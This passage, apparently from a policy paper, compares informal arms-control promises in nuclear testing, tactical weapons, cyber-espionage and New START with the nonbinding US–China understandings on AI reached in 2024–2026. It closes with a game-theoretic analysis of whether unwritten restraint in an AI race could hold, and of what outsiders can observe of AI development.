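Coe and Vaynman's distinction between agreements with and without inspections does not match the one between treaties and informal agreements. The interwar naval treaties were binding but relied on spies and newspapers rather than inspections, while the Iran nuclear deal had strict inspections but was nonbinding. Their theory therefore better explains whether states need a written text than whether they make it binding.

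Inspectors need written rules, because the two governments have to settle which sites inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give, what equipment they may bring and what happens if a guard turns them away. Rivals probably could not agree on all this through hints and gestures, or even in one conversation between leaders. Unwritten restraint is therefore realistic mainly when each side can monitor the other well enough from outside, or when neither has much to gain by cheating.

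An informal agreement does not solve the problem for states that need inspections but cannot tolerate them. An oral promise avoids inspections, but each side is still tempted to cheat and can see no more of what the other is doing. The theory predicts that neither a treaty nor an unwritten promise will last long between such states. They can still limit weapons that are easier to see, as the naval powers did when they capped battleships but not aircraft.

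### Four attempts

| Attempt | Promise | Form | Means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | No nuclear tests | Separate announcements | Earthquake detectors and air samples | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Withdraw whole classes of weapon and destroy many of them | Separate announcements | Intelligence, with no inspections | Never formally ended, but the United States says Russia did not fully comply |
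| Commercial cyber-espionage, 2015 | No government theft of trade secrets to help companies | An understanding that each side announced separately | Intelligence agencies and security companies | The United States accused China of breaking it |
| New START's limits after 2023 | Stay within the treaty's caps | Unilateral pledges beside a suspended treaty | Satellites and other intelligence | The treaty expired in 2026 with no confirmed replacement |

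### The pause in nuclear testing

In March 1958, just after completing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held back. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this violation released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension anyway, which allowed the pause to survive.

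Neither side could inspect the other. Schelling wrote in 1960 that both had probably complied, except perhaps by conducting the tests that were easiest to disguise. Experts had recently realised that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker signal, which made a ban look harder to police than it had a year earlier. Even a rule as simple as "no tests" left it unclear what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly conducted more than 30 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, but the United States did not regard them as weapons tests.

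At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. In October it tested the largest bomb ever exploded, equivalent to about 50 million tonnes of TNT. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the first Soviet test but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

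The pause in testing had lasted almost three years. Each side could easily see when the other exploded a large bomb, but not when it was preparing to, so the Soviet Union gained a lead of several months. A treaty with a notice period might have shortened that lead, if the Soviet Union had respected it. In 1963 the two countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory. It did not cover underground tests because the two countries had failed to agree on the inspections that such a ban seemed to require.

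### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried that the Soviet government might lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He acted without waiting for a Soviet promise but asked Gorbachev to take similar steps, which Gorbachev announced eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed the pledges for Russia and added to them.

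These announcements, now known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, covered weapons that no treaty had limited. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, had taken about nine years to negotiate. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former advocates of binding arms control came to believe in the 1990s that voluntary measures could reduce nuclear threats faster. The initiatives gave some support to that view.

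The two presidents did not arrange inspections or agree on definitions. The United States brought its weapons home within a year and destroyed thousands of them. Russia also made large cuts, but American officials later complained that it had not kept all its promises about ground-launched weapons. In recent years the US government has estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how many warheads Russia destroyed, because nobody verified how many it had in 1991.

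In Coe and Vaynman's theory, such weak monitoring can work only if states have little reason to cheat, and in 1991 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much. American commanders had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany after the Warsaw Pact collapsed. Moscow wanted to remove warheads from republics that were about to become independent. Both governments would probably have made many of these cuts alone, though each found its cuts easier to defend once the other had announced its own. The initiatives are therefore stronger evidence for the speed of informal agreements than for their ability to stop a state from doing something it badly wants to do.

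### The understanding on commercial spying

The United States accused Chinese hackers of stealing commercial secrets from American companies, charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, and let Beijing know in 2015 it was preparing sanctions. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, he and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The understanding did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

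The security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked in China's interests. The number of networks these groups broke into fell about 90 percent, from roughly 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

It is difficult to credit the agreement with the whole decline, because FireEye dated the start of the fall to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama met. FireEye mentioned several other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption, and American charges and threats of sanctions. Chinese leaders may have made the promise because they had already decided to bring military hackers under control, and the prospect of sanctions may have influenced both decisions.

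The count also includes only the intrusions that investigators detected, and Chinese hackers may have become more careful. Suppose investigators detected half of all intrusions in 2013 but only a quarter in 2016. A fall from 60 to 10 detected intrusions would then mean a fall from 120 to 40 actual intrusions, a decline of 67 percent instead of 83. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions against American technology and pharmaceutical companies beginning the day after the agreement.

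The United States and China reaffirmed the understanding in October 2017. By late 2018, after a trade war had begun, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it. That December, the Justice Department charged two men with a long campaign of theft from companies and said they worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

This promise lacked the clear limit that Schelling recommended, because whether an intrusion violated it depended on the hacker's purpose. Chinese hackers who copied the design of an aircraft engine might have wanted it for the air force, which the promise allowed, or for a commercial manufacturer, which it did not. American investigators could rarely see who used the design. They also had to establish that a government was behind the theft. An inspection regime would hardly have helped, because neither country would let the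 other examine its intelligence agencies.

### New START's limits after the inspections stopped

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country inspected the other's bases until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* reports that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, arguing that it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. But his government said it was not withdrawing from the treaty and pledged to respect the caps.

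The caps now depended on something close to parallel unilateral statements, although the treaty was still formally in force. Both governments could interpret the numbers using the treaty's definitions and twelve years of shared data, but that knowledge became less reliable as each side changed its forces. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors had been able to check how many warheads a missile carried. Satellites can't do this, although they can count missile silos and submarines fairly well.

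New START expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the treaty's caps for another year if the United States did too. Trump did not commit, and said he wanted China in any new agreement. China refused because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

That week the American news site Axios reported that American envoys and Russian officials had apparently reached an oral understanding in Abu Dhabi to stay within the old limits for six months while they began to discuss a new treaty. Neither government confirmed this. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss the report in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, on their arms control podcast.

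Jeffrey Lewis thought the reported understanding would restrain very little, because it came with no verification or agreed definitions. The United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its large submarines to comply with New START, and he believed it could reverse this. It could also add warheads to a submarine's missiles in port without Russia knowing. Russia could choose whether to call its new Oreshnik missile intermediate-range or long-range. Each government could then say it was observing the old caps while it increased its forces.

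The six months passed without an announced successor. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on 5 August 2026, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, that Moscow had offered to extend the limits but Washington had refused to hold talks under the existing conditions. If the two governments have continued to observe the limits since then, they have done so without a public commitment or an agreed way to check.

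On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement, the "Declaration toward Peace", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reports. They affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found similar versions on the websites of the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries, differing mainly in the order of the countries' names.

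The Shenzhen declaration has an agreed text but does not limit any weapons. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it set no deadline or format for talks and did not commit the three countries to a new treaty. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration contains no numerical limits or banned activities, so it does not replace the caps, and a government could do little to comply except attend meetings.

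### What the more durable limits had in common

The withdrawals of short-range weapons lasted longest, since the United States has not returned nuclear artillery to its army or tactical nuclear weapons to its surface ships. The pause in testing and Russia's pledge to respect New START's caps each lasted about three years. The understanding on commercial spying is harder to date but was probably failing within two or three years.

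The three more durable limits were fairly easy to state. Governments promised not to explode any bombs, to withdraw whole classes of weapon, or to stay below numbers that an earlier treaty had defined. Whether a theft violated the spying agreement depended on its motive, so honest observers could disagree about particular cases.

Each government also had its own reasons to hold back, at least for a time. In 1958 both superpowers had just finished large series of tests and faced public alarm about radioactive fallout. In 1991 both wanted to move weapons that had become a burden. After 2023 Russia was fighting an expensive war and had little need for more long-range warheads, while the United States was not ready to expand its arsenal quickly. When the reasons for the 1958 testing pause weakened, nothing else kept the Soviet Union from resuming tests. China's companies, by contrast, could benefit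 from stolen designs every year.

Monitoring was imperfect in every case, but it was good enough where a violator would have gained little before the other side noticed. Both superpowers kept their laboratories working during the pause in testing, and in 2023 each had missiles that could carry more warheads than it had loaded. These reserves reassured each side that it could respond to cheating, but they also made it easier for either side to leave an arrangement without warning, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

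New START also suggests that unwritten restraint can depend on an earlier treaty. Russia could promise in one sentence to respect the caps because negotiators had already spent a year deciding what counted as a deployed warhead and how to count a bomber. Rivals without agreed definitions would have to start with a simple limit, such as a complete halt to testing, or accept that each side will interpret the promise for itself.

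## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and in what form

Between November 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders reached four publicly known understandings on AI. They issued no joint text for any of the four and have announced no way to check compliance.

| Date | Subject | Published form | Legally binding? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A passage in each government's account of a meeting | No | None |
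| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | An announcement by China's foreign ministry | No | None needed, since outsiders can see whether officials meet |
| September 2026 | The dialogue again, and a channel for AI incidents | Two separate lists of results | Almost certainly not | None |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | No known text | No sign of it | None announced |

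The 2024 and November 2026 understandings concern what each country does with AI. In May and September 2026, the two governments agreed only to talk and to set up a way to contact each other.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House then announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

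China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, and official talks had recently stalled. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but apparently did not discuss who or what decides to launch a nuclear weapon, so even one sentence on the subject was new. Asia Financial noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

The sentence required little of the United States. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence also covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported that missiles were approaching, and a president believed it and ordered a launch, the president would still have kept to the statement, because a human made the decision.

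### The dialogue and the incident channel

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which mentions no date or agenda for the talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a system for reporting AI incidents. They spoke in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng xử lý 'các sự cố AI'* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. People were worried at the time about cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

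Each government published its own list of results after the visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appeared late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed the next day. The table compares the lists' passages on AI, with the American wording as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

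| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
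| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who operates the channel | Not stated | Not stated |

Officials must have agreed on much of this language beforehand, because the two lists match closely on other subjects too. Both describe a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", say that the countries "fought side by side to win the war" against common enemies in the 1940s, and mention the two pandas that China is leasing to Atlanta's zoo.

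Each government published its own version, so it could change the sentences it disliked. The White House wrote that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", in a list reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the Chinese version, Iran "should honor its commitment to not developing nuclear weapons".

The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list does not mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, since both governments evidently mean the same technology. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If one government later argued that the channel was only for such systems, the other would have no common text to cite in response.

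The difference over the date could have mattered sooner. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

Both governments used the verb "agree", which lawyers associate with treaties, but the other signs suggest the arrangement is not a treaty. Nobody signed a common document, neither list has an entry-into-force clause, and the Chinese title refers to "deliverables and understandings". The arrangement resembles the 2015 understanding on commercial cyber-espionage, which the two governments also announced separately.

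ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the incident channel to a nuclear hotline. A memorandum signed in June 1963 established the original hotline between Washington and Moscow. An annex specified a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and an exchange of teleprinters. Each government also agreed to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

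The two lists of September 2026 contain nothing comparable. Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into the network of an American hospital. The published texts leave open whether this counts as an incident, which Chinese agency the Americans should contact, and whether China would have to answer. Almost the only way either government could violate such an agreement would be to never set up the channel.

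According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum would give them a common text, but the announcement does not connect it with AI. The American list, as Tulsa Today reproduces it, does not include the memorandum.

Whether the promised exchange took place depends on what the governments meant by it. According to The Korea Times, they probably meant the next meeting between Trump and Xi. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, so on that reading the exchange took place. Press reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session between officials. By contrast, the Board of Trade, which the two leaders had created at their earlier summits, met by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced that meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,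 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The promise on military decisions is publicly known from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He worded it in three ways during the interview, as The Straits Times quotes him:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
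- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different rules, as three hypothetical cases show.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically fires at an incoming missile | Violation | Probably permitted | Permitted |
| A general orders an invasion, and drones then choose their own targets | Violation | Probably a violation | Permitted |
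| An AI system starts an invasion by itself | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The first wording would outlaw defensive weapons that many navies already use. The last would permit almost any use of autonomous weapons once a commander had ordered the operation to begin. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but no public text shows which version the presidents meant.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the White House used in 2024. An officer who watches an attack on a screen but cannot stop it is arguably involved in it. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

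The Chinese government described the conversation differently. In its official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, Xi said that the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries a nearly identical version from Xinhua, the state news agency, but refers to "safety risks", since the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety".

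Xi's reported remark on AI describes what the countries should do, not what they had just agreed, and does not mention the military. He had made the same point at the White House in September, when he called for ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His words in Shenzhen are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI, which could mean many things.

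Trump gave another description at a press conference on the day of Bessent's interview, saying that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announcement of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent described a rule that the leaders had already accepted, while Trump described rules that they still had to write. The two accounts may both be true, but they may not refer to the same agreement.

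The press reports of the military promise rely on Bessent, and none cites a written version. The White House did not answer a request for comment before The Epoch Times published Frudd (2026), *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions’*. According to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*, Bessent did not make clear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks.

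The two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued their declaration on nuclear war the same day, so the two were able to produce a joint text in Shenzhen when they wanted one. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

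An oral promise can bind a state, as it did in the Greenland case, but there the court knew what Norway's foreign minister had said and to whom. A treasury secretary's paraphrase on television is weak evidence of exactly what was promised, and even weaker evidence that either president meant to create a legal duty.

### No limit on AI development

None of these understandings limits the development of AI. They leave companies in both countries free to train models of any size and both armed forces free to build autonomous weapons. The Shenzhen understanding restricts only how the armed forces use AI, whichever of Bessent's wordings is used.

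The United States has explicitly refused to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not hold back, because slowing down would weaken its advantage over China. According to An ninh Thủ đô, he also said that he and Xi had spent little time on the subject, mostly discussing his new name for it.

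Trump was slightly more accommodating in November. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reports. But after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may object less to rules agreed with China alone than to global rules.

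The evidence about China's position is weaker. Trump wrote in September that leaving the technology alone was "China's position also", but this is his account of another government's view. Xi said that the two countries have the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, said in May that the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. In these statements, Xi and Guo assumed that development would continue. They neither offered to slow it nor refused to discuss a slowdown.

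The two countries are still competing. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and that the promise on military decisions was unrelated to this competition. Frudd also reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the US military's use of AI and drones.

The United States also tries to restrain China's AI development without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead (*Trump speaks highly of China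 visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The record up to November 2026 fits that description well.

### Multilateral declarations and one treaty

The two countries have also taken positions on several multilateral texts about AI. Governments have issued a declaration at each summit in an international series on AI that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. None of these declarations is binding or limits how powerful an AI system may become.

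| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (2025) | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signed | Did not sign |

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which relies on voluntary initiatives. The United States and China found it easy to join declarations that required so little of them, though each declined to join one.

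A separate series of summits deals with military AI. The United States and China both endorsed its first statement, in The Hague in 2023. In 2024 only the United States endorsed the second, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, China nevertheless accepted similar wording in a bilateral statement with Biden. In February 2026, nine months before Shenzhen, both countries declined to endorse the third statement, a nonbinding text on a similar subject, human responsibility for AI weapons.

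The exception to this informality is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 and that states outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. The United States signed during Biden's presidency, but it is not bound to carry out the convention unless it also ratifies it.

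The convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It ranks high on obligation, but low on precision because its duties are general, and low on delegation because no court enforces them. It excludes national defence, so even if both countries ratified it, it would not cover the military decisions that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

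## Why rival AI powers might prefer unwritten forbearance, and where it would fail

The United States and China have not promised each other to slow AI development. Suppose both became willing to stop racing for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get their way against any rival indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the danger of one state gaining such an advantage, but stress that this may be technically impossible, partly because the loser might still be able to retaliate. Governments may still act on the fear that a rival will gain it.

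Under unwritten forbearance, the two leaders would promise orally not to race, or each would hold back as long as the other did. Neither government has publicly explained why it might prefer this to a treaty, so the case for it is largely inferred from the general theories.

### How the theories apply to AI

The flexibility argument fits AI well, because technical limits go out of date quickly. Most proposals would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

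Suppose a treaty caps training at a fixed number of FLOP. After two years, a developer could match the best model the cap originally allowed with a ninth of that computing by the low estimate, or 1/3,600 by the high one. The cap would therefore permit increasingly capable models.

A treaty can authorize someone to revise its cap on computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests a panel of experts that meets regularly. It notes that the European Commission can already update the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. Rival powers would probably be more reluctant to give officials such authority. An oral promise "not to race" needs no revision, but only because it is so vague. It doesn't specify what counts as racing, whereas a halt to nuclear tests had a fairly clear boundary.

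Slow ratification is a second reason to avoid a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Senate could easily take longer than that to consider a treaty, and might then reject it.

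An oral promise doesn't need Senate approval, but a president might still need Congress to carry it out. Kennedy could order the armed forces to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but private companies train America's leading AI models. To stop them, a president would probably need new legislation or emergency powers, and using either would reveal the change of policy. Xi could act more quietly. Leading Chinese AI companies must assist their government at any time, according to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

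Leaders who have publicly rejected limits also have a reason to keep a promise unwritten. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not hold back, so signing a cap soon afterwards would be an obvious reversal. He could instead present a slower pace as a domestic safety measure, much as American officials told Turkey that its missiles were obsolete. But a leader can also break a secret promise without public embarrassment. This motive applies mainly to the United States, since Xi has not ruled out limits in the same way.

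Both governments also want to hide what their AI systems can do. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that how long the new incident channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Reporting an accident reveals much less than allowing a data centre to be inspected. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to avoid inspections, but Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that rivals that need inspections and refuse them may end up with no lasting restraint.

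The power account suggests a further motive for avoiding a treaty, which would have to deal with the American lead over China. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share that lead, and Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An equal cap would let China draw level, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead". An unequal cap would preserve the lead, but China would have to accept inferiority in writing, as Japan did in 1922 when it agreed to a smaller battle fleet than those of Britain and the United States.

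An oral promise lets both governments postpone this argument. The United States does not have to fix or reveal its lead in writing, and China does not have to accept second place. But they may later disagree about what they promised. If they agree only to "hold back", the Americans may think the promise lets them stay ahead, while the Chinese may think it lets them catch up before holding back.

### When the prize is decisive

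These motives explain why leaders might make an unwritten promise, but are little guide to whether they would keep it. In the repeated game, restraint lasts only if the discount factor is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual cheating. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.50.

Suppose a decisive AI capability raises T, the payoff from cheating, to 50. The threshold becomes 47/49, or about 0.96. If violating a treaty reduces that payoff by 1, to 49, the threshold falls only to 46/48, which is still about 0.96.

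Even a very patient government may fall short of a discount factor of 0.96, because it also discounts benefits it may never receive. If it sees a 10 percent chance each year that the arrangement will end for some other reason, such as a change of president, its discount factor cannot exceed 0.90.

Detection matters much more. If the rival catches 90 percent of attempts early enough to stop them, and a failed attempt yields nothing, a cheater has a 10 percent chance of winning 50. The expected prize is then 5, and the threshold falls back to 0.50.

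| Attempts caught in time | Expected prize | Threshold for an informal promise | Threshold for a treaty (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Legal form makes almost no difference in the first two rows. It matters in the last because good detection has already made cheating less attractive, so a treaty's modest penalty can be enough to deter a state from cheating.

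A penalty would have to be 45 times as large as the treaty's to deter violations as well as 90 percent detection does. Damage to reputation is unlikely to be that severe. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. A country with a decisive advantage might also no longer need other governments' cooperation.

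### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, a state that cheats benefits for one year before ordinary rivalry resumes. A decisive advantage would last, and the loser could not retaliate, so the temptation to cheat would be even greater than the table shows.

Doubts about the prize have the opposite effect. If a government thinks a successful race has only a 10 percent chance of bringing a decisive advantage, the expected prize falls to 5 without any detection. A government may also fear losing control of the technology. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

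Whether such a fear would stop a government from cheating depends on how bad it thinks disaster would be relative to the value of winning. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 90 percent chance of winning 50. The expected prize falls to 5 only if disaster would be as bad as losing 400, eight times the value of winning. A leader who regards extinction as immeasurably bad will easily reach that figure, but one who thinks mainly of ordinary accidents will not.

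If both governments believed that winning was this dangerous, they could restrain themselves without a treaty or much ability to detect cheating. But each would need to know that the other believed it too, or it would fear being cheated, which the model also leaves out. Suppose a state's payoff from losing the race is −50, and it thinks there is a probability q that its rival is secretly winning. Restraint is then worth 3(1 − q) − 50q, while an open race is worth 1, so the state will prefer to race if q exceeds 2/53, or about 4 percent. Two honest governments could therefore start a race because neither could rule out that the other was cheating.

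A US-China agreement would also not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, it would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

The largest AI projects are hard to hide. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a yardstick, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites can usually spot sites with more than 10,000 such chips from their size, substations and heat. Even commercial satellite images show the transmission lines that serve factories with similar power needs. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

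New advanced chips are also fairly easy to track, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Sales records show who has them, at least until someone smuggles or resells them.

| What outsiders can watch | What they can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large buildings | Where the data centres are and roughly how big | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one |
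| Electricity and heat | Roughly how many chips are working | Gains from more efficient chips and algorithms |
| Chip production and sales | Who bought new chips | Smuggled chips, and those at military sites |
| Published models and research | What developers choose to reveal | Models and methods that a company uses only internally |

The gap in the first row is a serious problem for a promise not to race. A data centre that answers customers' questions by day might train a stronger model at night. Satellite images cannot show which of these it is doing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

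Algorithmic progress makes detection harder each year. A computer with 16 H100s costs about $500,000, and its chips draw only 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues calculate that it could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it would need almost two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same computer could train an equally capable model in about 11 weeks. This estimate ignores other bottlenecks such as memory, and a model of that size is well below today's frontier. But the same trend would gradually allow projects that outsiders cannot detect to train more dangerous models.

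Developers may also spread a training run across many small sites. Barnett notes that research on such distributed training continues and that companies are trying to automate AI research. A company could use a powerful model internally to improve the next one, without a public release for foreign governments to notice. Once a model exists, its developer can hardly prove that it has deleted every copy, because even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a single disk.

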